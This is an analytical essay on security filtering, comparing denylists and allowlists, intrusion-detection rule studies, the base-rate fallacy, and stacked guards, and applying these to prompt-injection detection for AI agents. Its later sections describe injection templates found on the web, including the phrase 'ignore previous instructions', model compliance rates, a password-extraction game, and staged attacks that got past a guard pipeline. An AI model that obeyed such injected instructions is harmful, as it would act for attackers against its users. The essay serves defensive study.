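Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, argued that antivirus vendors were listing the wrong things. A typical antivirus package knew of more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. It would be far easier to keep track of those 30 and block everything else, and that list wouldn't grow when somebody wrote another virus. He called the underlying mistake "default permit". Any denylist works this way, so a defender who relies on one has to learn about every new attack in time to block it.

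Ranum had tried this on an online banking project. His client wanted to divert known attacks away from the bank's website, but he persuaded the client to list every correctly formed web address for the site and send all other requests to a locked-down server. He reports that the site held up well over the years, though he gives no figures.

When he put the idea to executives, they typically said their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He asked in reply how someone can be a chief technology officer without knowing what the technology is doing. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the list any easier to maintain.

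*Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (Schneier, 2011), Schneier's half of a debate with Ranum, explains why denylists had lasted. Computers are so complicated and their uses so varied that limiting people to a fixed set of programs rarely makes sense, except in places like hotel lobbies. A denylist also needs no extra staff, because software can apply it almost for free.

An allowlist needs updating whenever the software it covers changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Does it Matter if It's Black or White(listing)?* quotes Daniel Power of Spamina, who said the method would be perfect for people with a single computer that never changed or received a patch. A patch replaces part of a program, so a list that identifies programs by their exact contents needs a new entry each time. Harry Sverdlove of Bit9, which sold allowlisting software, repeated Ranum's point that the programs people want are far fewer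 than the ones they don't, but conceded that the method takes more thought.

It isn't always clear what belongs on an allowlist, either. Virus Bulletin's *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) reduces the difficulty to two questions: what is a program, and which programs are good? A company may approve a word processor, but a document can contain macros, small programs that the word processor runs. The company then has to decide whether its list should cover documents too. The first question also applies to denylists.

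### How application allowlisting has fared

Allowlisting has worked best where one company controls the whole platform. Schneier's main example is the iPhone, which ran only programs Apple had approved. He thought Apple did this mostly for commercial reasons and promoted it partly as a security measure, and he noted that the restriction hadn't seemed to hurt sales.

Allowing only approved programs to run has been harder on ordinary office computers. The Australian government requires many of its bodies to do this as one of eight basic defenses. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), an annual report from the Australian Signals Directorate, shows that 57 percent of government bodies met the required standard for this control in 2022–23, 36 percent in 2023–24 and 48 percent in 2024–25. The figures come from a survey in which the bodies report their own progress.

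ASD made the standard stricter in November 2023, so the drop doesn't mean that organizations switched the control off. It did so partly because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate software already on the victim's computer. The new standard requires organizations to review their rules every year. It also requires them to add Microsoft's recommended blocklist to their allowlist, evidently because some approved programs could do too much, as happened with Claude Code's list of safe commands.

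In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), Microsoft announced that Windows would move toward a loose form of allowlisting, in which only properly signed programs run by default and users and administrators can grant exceptions. A signature here is a cryptographic mark that shows who published a program, not an attack signature. Microsoft's approach is much more permissive than Ranum's list of 30, since it admits any program with a valid signature.

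Microsoft plans to introduce the change in phases. Its November follow-up, *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026), is about a feature that helps people check a PC's security state. According to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026), early testers already have it, but a broader release isn't due until 2027.

### Signatures and anomalies in intrusion detection

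A virus scanner examines files, whereas an intrusion detection system examines activity, such as network traffic or logs of what a computer's users and programs do. The system raises an alarm when something looks like an attack, and a person then investigates. Early researchers, including Dorothy Denning in 1987, identified two ways to detect attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes both.

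Signature detection works much like a virus scanner, but it uses a list of undesirable behavior instead of search strings. An anomaly detector typically learns what is normal for a particular user or computer and flags whatever is unusual, in effect building an allowlist from observation. It might therefore catch new attacks, but a patient attacker can gradually train it to treat bad behavior as normal.

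Wagner and Soto, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), introduced the mimicry attack, another way to defeat anomaly detectors. The intruder disguises the attack as normal activity, for instance by mixing harmless steps with the harmful ones until the whole sequence looks ordinary. Wagner and Soto used this method to break one published detector.

Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, thought that researchers had come to focus too much on mimicry. They accepted that mimicry could be a serious threat in some circumstances, but argued that it mattered no more than false alarms or the range of attacks a detector catches.

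### Axelsson's base-rate calculation

Axelsson's calculation shows why false alarms matter so much. He imagines a site with a few dozen computers that together produce a million log records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records, so about 20 of the million records come from intrusions.

Let I mean that a record is hostile and A that it sets off an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

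P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate. Suppose the system detects every hostile record and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It then raises 20 real alarms a day and about 10 false ones from the other 999,980 records, so about a third of all alarms are false.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
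|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

The detection rate has little effect on the last column because so few of the records are hostile. The false alarm rate matters much more because it applies to nearly all of the million records. People who judge a detector by its accuracy and forget how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy.

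Axelsson believed that even with the detector in the second row, the operator would soon learn to ignore alarms. This seems too pessimistic for such a small site. If the ten records of an intrusion count as one event, as he also suggests, the first row amounts to three alarms a day, two of them real, and most people would keep checking them. He had no experiments on intrusion detection operators and relied on studies of places like power stations and paper mills. His argument is stronger for the last row, where the operator would face about 100 false alarms a day for every two real ones.

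He then compared published test results with a target of 70 percent detection at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency, came close, as did a statistical detector that other researchers had tested on the activity of nine Unix programs. The two systems he classed as anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times the target. With the weaker systems in his comparison, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 alarms would be real.

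The good result for signatures had two qualifications. Detection rates in the DARPA evaluation fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors. The harmless traffic was also simulated and changed little between training and testing, which may have made the false alarm rates look better than they would be in practice. Axelsson adds that a designer can make a signature more general to catch more variations of an attack, but only by accepting more false alarms. Scanner authors had already faced the same trade-off with polymorphic viruses.

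The same calculation applies to a guard on the email assistant. The improved detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained flagged 0.6 percent of harmless texts. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a guard with that rate flags about 60 harmless messages for every attack it could catch. The harmless texts in the test contained suspicious-looking words, so the rate on ordinary mail may well be lower. If the guard blocks messages automatically, nobody has to investigate the alarms, but the owner loses those 60 legitimate messages.

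*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma this creates for people who respond to alarms. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. The article proposes rules for how to respond, which it calls waiting-time policies.

### What joined signatures

Antivirus vendors kept signatures and added other methods. Marx and Dessmann note that by 2007, products also blocked dangerous web addresses and used reputation services to judge websites. Network Computing's *Blacklisting Meets Whitelisting* reported that Kaspersky Lab, whose suite already contained a virus scanner, a firewall and behavioral detection, would add an allowlist that drew on Bit9's database of known programs.

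Marx and Dessmann proposed a similar combination for sorting the thousands of new files that arrived each day. The first step would compare a file with lists of known malicious and harmless files. Several scanners would then examine it before it ran in sandboxes that recorded what it did. Each step would add or subtract points, and a person would look only at files whose score remained unclear. They warned that sandboxes can miss malware too, because some malware tries to detect that it is in one, and some stays inactive until a particular date.

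Antivirus and intrusion detection systems still use signatures because they take little computation to apply and, when they are specific enough, rarely match anything harmless. Signatures can also identify exactly which virus is present, which is necessary for repairing an infected file.

Old attacks also persist. The email worms at the top of Microsoft's 2007 ranking included variants of Netsky and Bagle, some of them several years old. They kept circulating because the owners of infected computers didn't notice or didn't care, and one infected computer could send tens of thousands of messages. Marx and Dessmann thought even an outdated scanner would probably stop these worms, and they wanted the old entries to stay on the WildList so that every new product would have to stop them too.

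## Does a longer list of patterns make a system safer?

The number of attacks a list stops depends on which attacks arrive and how many of them it recognizes, and the list's length affects only how many it recognizes. Most entries in a virus scanner probably never matched a file on a given user's computer, while a single entry for the email worm Netsky could stop thousands of messages.

### How much a pattern adds

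Suppose the attacks on a system fall into n types. Let fᵢ be the share of all attacks that belong to type i, and let dᵢ be the probability that the list catches an attack of that type. Then:

share of attacks caught = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The number of patterns doesn't appear in the formula. A new pattern helps only if it catches attacks that people attempt and that the existing patterns miss. The gain is f times the increase in d.

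As a made-up example, take two lists that protect the email assistant. One has 20 patterns for the most common attack wordings. The other has 1,000 patterns, but most cover tricks with invisible characters.

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Caught by 20 patterns | Caught by 1,000 patterns | Share after attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to ignore earlier instructions | 60% | 90% | 20% | 10% |
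| Fake system messages | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Invisible characters | 10% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Ordinary-looking requests | 10% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The short list catches 75 percent of attacks and the long one 23.5 percent. If the attackers then switch to ordinary-looking requests, as in the last column, the short list catches only 15.5 percent and the long one about 7 percent, although neither list has changed. More patterns for the first three types wouldn't help much then, because even a list that caught every attack of those types would stop only 20 percent of the total.

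The formula also counts all attacks equally. To estimate expected loss from the share caught, one has to weight each type of attack by how often it succeeds if nothing stops it and how much harm it does. A list that catches 90 percent of attacks may prevent very little harm if those attacks would have failed anyway.

### Nine years of alerts from 130,000 rules

Network intrusion detection has the best records of how well long lists work in practice. For *Ruling the Rules* (2022), Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán worked with a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks. Its sensors match traffic against signatures called rules, such as a known malicious address or a string that appears in a particular attack. The company bought rules from two commercial suppliers and wrote its own, for a total of about 130,000.

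Over nine years, these rules raised 62 million alerts. The company's analysts thought 1.2 percent of the alerts deserved a closer look and grouped those into about 150,000 incidents. They labeled 16 percent of the incidents false positives and judged that 9 percent carried a significant risk to the client.

672 rules, about 0.5 percent of the total, produced 80 percent of the alerts. More than 110,000 rules, or 85 percent, never produced any. The second figure is uncertain because the records only partly overlap in time. The alert logs end in mid-2018, whereas the records of the commercial rules start around then and continue to 2021, so rules written after the logs ended could not appear in them. On the other hand, the count leaves out rules that the suppliers deleted before the records began.

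The company could not have kept only the 672 busiest rules without losing useful detections. Analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of them. The scans and break-in attempts that reach every network on the internet all day presumably triggered many of the others. The article's abstract says that 0.5 percent of the rules accounted for over 80 percent of both alerts and incidents, but its detailed results show that incidents were spread much more evenly across rules. Some 6,720 rules, only about 5 percent of the list, contributed to at least one incident, and it took 4,806 of them to account for 80 percent of incidents.

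The company's own rules made up 3 percent of the total but contributed to 27 percent of the incidents that turned out to be real. On average, 74 percent of the incidents involving one of these rules were real, compared with 68 and 65 percent for the two suppliers' rules. The company wrote its rules for threats to its own clients that it thought the suppliers had neglected, which in the formula are types with a high f and a low d.

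Vermeer and colleagues also found that the rulesets barely overlapped, either in what their rules were written to detect or in the addresses they listed. This suggests that each supplier covers only a small part of what attackers do, which is a reason to buy more than one list. The company therefore switched everything on, and each sensor ran more than 65,000 rules.

The seven rule writers and analysts interviewed for the study saw little harm in keeping old rules. One said an old rule should stay because an attacker might still use the old version of a tool. None of them mentioned that most rules never fire. They have a point, since a rule against a rare but devastating attack may be worth having even if it doesn't fire for decades. But a rule that has never fired gives its owner no evidence that it works, because the attack may never have come or the rule may have missed it. Alert logs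 can't distinguish these cases, so the study gives no figure for the share of attacks caught.

### What happens when all the rules are on

Measuring that share requires testing the rules against known attacks. Researchers did this on a Swedish cyber range, an isolated network built for practice attacks. They made 1,143 attempts with 267 exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and recorded the traffic. They then ran it through Snort, a widely used open-source detector, with each of 12 rulesets from two suppliers, Emerging Threats and the Sourcefire Vulnerability Research Team.

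Both suppliers ship many rules switched off, probably because the rules are outdated or raise too many false alarms. With the default rules, Snort raised a top-priority alert for 39 percent of the attack attempts when it used Emerging Threats' rules and 31 percent when it used Sourcefire's. With every rule switched on, the figures rose to 87 and 74 percent. The attacks and suppliers stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a longer list can catch far more attacks.

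Switching on every rule also increased false alarms, producing 255 percent more alerts when the researchers played 544 recordings of harmless traffic. Rulesets that detected more attacks also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.81. Axelsson's base-rate calculation shows how quickly such an increase can hide the real alerts among false ones.

Some of the extra detection also had little to do with the attacks. With all the Emerging Threats rules on, Snort detected every attack on a web browser because one generic rule matched the name the test browser used to identify itself. Another rule matched random strings generated by Metasploit, the toolkit that supplied the exploits. That rule could catch criminals who use Metasploit, but it would miss the same attack from someone who wrote their own code.

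Rules can also cite a flaw but miss most attacks on it. The researchers tested one Windows flaw from 2008 with 172 combinations of target and payload (the code an exploit delivers). The default Emerging Threats rules that cited this flaw detected two of them. Anyone who searched the list for the flaw's official number would have found it and might have assumed they were protected. When the researchers turned on all the rules, more general ones caught other versions of the attack by detecting the type of code it injected.

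Díaz-Verdejo, Muñoz-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection Capabilities of Signature-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran a similar test on attacks against websites but also used real traffic. They measured detection on seven collections of known attacks, then ran the detectors on 14 million requests that a university library's website received in one month and checked by hand which alerts were real.

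| Rules and setting | Average detection on the collections | Alerts in the real traffic | Real attacks among the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort, recommended rules | 8% | 57 | 57 |
| Snort, medium | 79% | 85,641 | 1,356 |
| Snort, all rules | 83% | 91,791 | 1,356 |
| ModSecurity, low | 6% | 2,299 | 868 |
| ModSecurity, medium | 52% | 23,820 | 1,714 |
| Nemesida, default | 64% | 2,551 | 2,127 |

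Switching Snort from its recommended rules to its medium setting greatly increased detection. Enabling all rules raised detection by another four percentage points on the collections, but in the real traffic it added 6,150 false alarms and caught no additional attacks.

More surprisingly, the free version of Nemesida, a commercial product, did worse than the full set of Snort rules on the collections but found over 50 percent more attacks in the real traffic, with about one thirty-sixth as many alerts. One likely reason is that the two tests use different values of f. The collections contained what their compilers had gathered, including some attacks they had generated from Snort's own rules, while the library's traffic contained what attackers tried that month.

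The researchers then looked for the source of the false alarms. Snort's medium setting used 3,198 rules, but only 35 fired. The rule that fired most often raised 53,738 alerts. It matched requests for robots.txt, a public file that lists which parts of a site search engines should visit. The researchers spent about 16 hours finding 19 rules to switch off, which removed all 84,285 false alarms and kept all 1,356 real ones.

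The list became far more useful when Díaz-Verdejo and colleagues removed 19 of its 3,198 rules, a cut of less than 1 percent. The share of alerts that were real rose from under 2 percent to 100 percent. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because they chose the 19 rules and counted the remaining alarms on the same month of traffic. A rule they removed might have caught an attack that nobody tried that month.

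### When a growing list catches less

Suppliers add, delete and rewrite rules and change which are on by default, so a list can grow and get worse at the same time. In *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity*, Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023) replayed the same recorded attacks against rulesets from four successive years.

Snort's rule files grew between 2017 and 2020. On one recording, its detection rate fell by more than 5 percent from 2017 to 2018 and by a little under 1 percent the year after, then rose by more than 19 percent in 2020. On a second recording, it fell only from 2017 to 2018. Suricata, a similar detector with rules from a different supplier, improved slightly every year on both recordings.

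In Snort's case, Asad and colleagues traced the changes on each recording to five rules. Most of the other rules that fired did so equally often every year. One of the five on the first recording was new in 2020 and flagged connections that lacked the usual opening exchange between two computers. It raised thousands of alerts. Some of the improvement in detection came with more false alarms, as 1.6 percent less harmless traffic passed without an alert that year.

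This experiment used only two recordings of simulated attacks, from 2017 and 2018. It shows that a larger rule file doesn't necessarily detect more attacks, but it can't show how often a larger file detects fewer.

A rule writer may have a good reason to make a rule catch less. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 changes to the monitoring company's own rules. The most common kind, 36 percent of the changes, made a rule more specific, perhaps to reduce false alarms. Rules that had caused at least one false incident were about twice as likely to be updated as rules that had caused only real ones. Staff notice when a rule wastes their time on false alarms, but they get no alert when it misses an attack.

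### New rules, old rules and badly written rules

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) examined which individual rules had helped to catch real attacks at a security operations center, a team that monitors other organizations' networks. They used data from two of the center's customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the center's roughly 290,000 rules raised about 30 million alerts. Excluding rules that the center treated as background information, only 791 rules fired. The center reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded.

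Four of the 42 incidents set off only rules that were one to seven days old, so a center that updated its list once a month might well have missed them. Another ten set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, including one unchanged for more than nine. A center that had deleted those rules to keep its list short would have missed these incidents.

One of the old rules, from 2014, targeted Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords. Zeus finds its operators by trying many random-looking web addresses, most of which don't exist. The rule described the general form of these addresses and raised an alert only after several failed attempts. It caught different malware that used the same method, and it caused hardly any false alarms. An exact list of Zeus addresses would have been longer and probably would have missed the other malware.

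The center said it had reported every incident within its scope. This is hard to verify, because an attack that no rule recognized might leave no report. The figures therefore show which rules contributed to known detections, but not how many attacks the rules missed.

The researchers also examined 54 of the noisiest rules and found that many could have been better written. One rule flagged web requests from a standard component of the Go programming language because some malware uses it. Plenty of harmless software uses it too, and one such program could set off an alert with every request. Other rules raised an alert for any attempted attack, whether or not it had worked, or raised a separate alert for each of a thousand identical requests.

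An analyst at the center rewrote some noisy rules to fix such problems, without making the list longer. Over 27 days in real use, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the originals, a reduction of 98 percent. On a standard set of recorded attacks, they still detected every successful attack the originals had detected, although they deliberately ignored a failed attempt to guess a password.

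Some of the trade-off remains even with better rules. In three of the six groups of rules that Teuwen and Zambon compared, rules that matched a more general feature of an attack created significantly more unnecessary work. The Zeus rule was general and still raised few false alarms, but its author had found a feature that harmless software rarely has.

Some buyers and sellers try to avoid the problems of counting rules by counting the kinds of attack the rules cover. The usual reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques, such as scanning a network or breaking in through a public website. The center had labeled its rules with these techniques, but about 26 percent of the rules the researchers inspected didn't fit any single technique.

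A technique may also count as covered when its rule is poor. One of the center's rules was supposed to detect break-ins to ColdFusion, a program for running websites, by watching for requests to its administration page. The rule matched only one of three addresses in the relevant security advisory, and most of its false alarms came from servers that didn't run ColdFusion. As with the Windows flaw, a tick in the catalog shows only that d is above zero for some version of the attack, so d could be 1 percent or 99 percent.

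### Prompt injections on the live web

One argument for lists is that most attackers copy what they have seen elsewhere, so a short list of crude patterns may stop nearly all of them. The formula supports this argument if a few types account for most attacks and the list catches them well. Whether this is true of prompt injection depends on what people are planting in web pages and emails.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for injections at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025. They collected typical phrases from earlier research and reports, then generated variations by replacing words such as verbs and nouns, for a total of 3,963 phrases. They searched for these phrases and checked the matches through automatic grouping and manual inspection.

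The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the crawl. Adding those found through two services that scan the internet for connected computers brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95 percent came from 54 templates, and about 73 percent came from the ten templates found on the most pages. All ten include an instruction to ignore or disregard earlier instructions, which the most common one follows with a request for random numbers. Two or three well-written patterns could catch nearly three quarters of these injections.

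The search also shows that checking text against a list can take little computing power. The researchers considered machine-learning detectors, but these needed too much computing power for over a billion pages. They instead used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in a single pass through the text. The time this takes grows with the length of the text, so additional phrases add very little. A match also identifies the phrase responsible, so the owner of a blocked message can see why it was blocked.

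The phrases matched about 10,700 pages in the crawl that contained no injection, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. These false alarms were fewer than one in 100,000 of the addresses searched, about the rate that Axelsson set as a target for intrusion detection. But real injections were so rare that false alarms still made up more than half of the flagged pages.

This is probably the best evidence for short lists, but it is seriously limited because the researchers could only find injections that contained one of their phrases. They would have missed an injection worded as a normal request, like the contest email that offered pizza and beer. They chose many of the phrases to find direct attempts to override the model's task, so it is unsurprising that 99 percent of the injections they found were of this kind. The study shows that many crude injections exist and resemble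 each other, but not what share of all injections they represent.

Most of the injections also don't seem very dangerous. Website operators had planted about 81 percent of those in the crawl on their own sites, to stop AI systems from using their content, identify automated visitors, or promote themselves. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate dropped to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input preserved the page's structure.

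A list that blocked all of these thousands of real prompt injections might still reduce expected loss very little, because few of them would have worked, and the usual result would have been random numbers in a summary. A single email that gets an assistant to change a supplier's payment details could cost more than all of them combined.

The frequencies also depend on whether we count injections or hosts. One template, which asks for a story on some topic, makes up almost 10 percent of the injections, but the researchers found it on only two hosts. Another makes up about 7 percent and appears on 1,018 hosts. An agent that never visits the story template's two hosts will never encounter that template. A buyer needs the values of f for the pages and messages that its own agent will read.

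Even the figure of 3,963 phrases is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a filter should catch any of six verbs, followed by any of five adjectives and then any of four nouns, as in "ignore previous instructions". A programmer can list all 120 phrases or write one pattern with alternatives. Both versions catch exactly the same texts, so a company can advertise a bigger number just by listing the phrases separately.

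### How quickly a new entry helps

The remaining argument for lists is speed. Retraining a model or redesigning an agent can take a long time, but somebody can add a phrase to a filter within hours of seeing a new attack. If the attacker sends the same text to many people, this could protect most of them.

Suppose a campaign sends 10,000 copies of an email at a steady rate over 24 hours, and a pattern that matches all of them is added to the filter after three hours. About 1,250 copies get through, and the filter stops the other 8,750. If the pattern is added after two days, it stops none of them. In this case, one timely pattern stops more of these emails than any number of patterns for last year's campaigns.

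Suppliers have not always been this fast. In *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011) found a median delay of 146 days between exploits and the corresponding updates in their sample. That was 15 years ago. The center that Teuwen and Zambon studied updated its rules every day, and the four incidents that only week-old rules caught suggest that doing so was worthwhile.

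Speed matters partly because a rule is often most useful when it is new. Vermeer and colleagues found that the monitoring company's own rules contributed to the most incidents per week shortly after their introduction, and that the number fell over the following weeks. Attackers may have moved on, or the clients may have fixed the flaws.

But a rushed rule can also do harm. The company tested many of its rules before using them on clients' networks, and 26 percent of the tested rules never got past testing. One analyst said a test usually lasts a day or two, and preferably a week. The median was 11 days for tested rules that later contributed to an incident. A phrase that someone adds to an email filter within hours has had no such test, and if it is common in ordinary mail, the filter will start blocking legitimate messages just as quickly.

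A fast update also requires somebody to notice the attack. In a mass campaign, the first victims may report it in time to protect the others. But a criminal who sends one plausible email to one company's assistant may never send it again, so a pattern written afterward may catch nothing.

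## Does adding more guards make a system safer?

A developer who doesn't trust one guard can add a second and a third, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Security engineers call this defense in depth. How well it works depends on whether the guards miss the same attacks, and a developer can't tell that from the number of guards.

### The arithmetic of stacking guards

Suppose the email assistant has three guards and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one guard doesn't change the chance that the others miss, then all three will miss an attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

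Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks get past all three guards for a shared reason. They might be polite requests that contain nothing suspicious, for example. Each guard still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3 percent of the others. If the guards fail independently on those, the share of attacks that the stack misses is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent. This is fifty times as many as before, although a test of each guard on its own would give the same 10 percent in both cases.

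Guards also block harmless requests. If each of n guards has a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and the false alarms are independent, together they block a fraction 1 − 0.99ⁿ of harmless requests.

| Guards | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, 5% shared | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

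When guards miss the same attacks, going from two guards to five hardly changes the number of missed attacks but more than doubles the false alarms. If five such guards check 20 harmless messages during one agent task, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63 percent.

The last column also assumes that the guards flag harmless messages independently. Five guards would block 1 percent of harmless messages if they all flagged the same ones, and 5 percent if no two ever flagged the same one.

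### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers had already relied on this kind of multiplication for ordinary software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates expected the versions to fail independently, which would make the whole system far more reliable than any single version.

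*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

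Six of the versions never failed, and 17 others were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one version. For instance, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Versions from both universities shared faults, so having the same teachers can't be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who never talk to each other still make mistakes in the same places.

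Supporters of the method disputed this study, which used one small program. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Even if the result holds generally, extra versions can be useful. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that in experiments of this kind the combined systems were much more reliable on average than single versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

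Independence is also hard to verify. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

### Why guards miss the same attacks

Littlewood and Strigini applied the mathematics of multi-version software to intrusion detection. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so let θA(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let QA be the average of θA over the attacks that actually arrive. Define θB and QB in the same way for detector B. Assume that, for any particular attack, the two detectors fail independently. Then:

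P(both miss the next attack) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, cov, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. In the example above, where the guards have shared failures, 5.3 percent of attacks get past both. The product of their miss rates accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and the covariance for the other 4.3. The covariance can also be negative, if each guard is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then misses fewer attacks than it would if their failures were independent.

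An attack that gets past one language model guard is probably more likely to get past another. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of attacks will probably miss the same kinds of attack. Guards may also be built on the same underlying model, or on the model they protect.

There is some evidence that the last of these matters. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) at the security company Lakera analyzed an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. One defense used a second call to the same model to check whether the answer gave the password away. It was weaker than expected. The researchers thought this was partly because both calls were vulnerable to the same attacks, and partly because the checker relied too much on the examples in its instructions.

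Using different models and training data for each guard doesn't help if the text they check lacks the necessary information. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, a department head may or may not have approved a travel refund, and the guards can't tell which from the text.

Attackers can also look for weaknesses in a whole stack of guards. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard pipeline that had held attack success to 0 percent in ordinary tests. Staged attacks against it succeeded 71 percent of the time, even though it was set to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests.

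### When a second product helps

Many organizations already run more than one security product, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that evidence on how well this works is rare. Some of it comes from a study of antivirus software, *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) ran 1,599 malware samples, which decoy computers had collected over 178 days, through the signature engines of 32 antivirus products. *Diversity for Security*, also by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, summarizes the results as showing that using more than one product could significantly improve detection.

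All 32 engines used signatures, so products can complement each other without using different methods. It may be enough that their vendors have collected different signatures. Vermeer and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap between suppliers of network rules.

Asad and colleagues tested combinations of the network detectors Snort and Suricata on recorded attacks. Raising an alarm when either detector fired caught considerably more attacks than either detector alone, but caused the most false alarms. Requiring both to fire caused the fewest false alarms but caught the fewest attacks. Adding a second detector therefore reduces either missed attacks or false alarms and increases the other, depending on how the two detectors are combined.

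Two detectors can seem more different than they are. *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems* (Asad and Gashi, 2022) compared alerts from Snort and Suricata on real university traffic and found very little overlap. A later study concluded that this result was misleading because the comparison matched alerts by their exact times and port numbers, while the two detectors often respond to slightly different moments or connections in the same attack. Two guards can likewise produce different alerts and still miss the same attacks.

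### What each extra prompt injection detector adds

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured the gain from individual detectors in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam develops. It started with 26 detectors that look for text patterns and added two others. The alignment detector compares a text with known attacks, allowing for synonyms and extra words, using a method biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. The style detector looks for an abrupt change in writing style and works only on longer texts.

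| Test set | Attacks | Caught by 26 pattern detectors | With alignment detector | With style detector | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 60 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| LLMail-Inject (sample) | 1,000 | 978 | 980 | 978 | 980 |
| AgentHarm | 176 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| AgentDojo | 35 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Made-up documents | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The same 26 detectors caught nearly 98 percent of attacks in one set and under 2 percent in another. Adding the alignment detector caught 13 more attacks in the first set but no more in AgentHarm, which mostly tests for harmful requests rather than injections. On the made-up documents, each new detector caught the same six attacks that the patterns had missed, so using both caught no more than using either one.

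On a separate set of 339 harmless texts, the alignment detector also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13. A developer whose harmless inputs resemble those texts and whose attackers resemble those in LLMail-Inject would probably be better off without the detector.

These gains may not carry over to new attacks, because Munirathinam created the made-up documents knowing what the new detectors look for. On 50 new documents, 30 with less conspicuous attacks and 20 harmless, the style detector alone caught none of the attacks and flagged 2 of the harmless documents. The patterns and both new detectors together caught 22 of the attacks.

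In another test, the tool ran with 34 detectors against 20 attacks designed to evade the style detector, and it caught all 20. One classifier flagged every attack, four other detectors flagged some, and the remaining 29 flagged none. With the classifier switched off, the other detectors still caught 14. But the attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, so this test can't show how well the tool would work against someone trying to evade all of its detectors.

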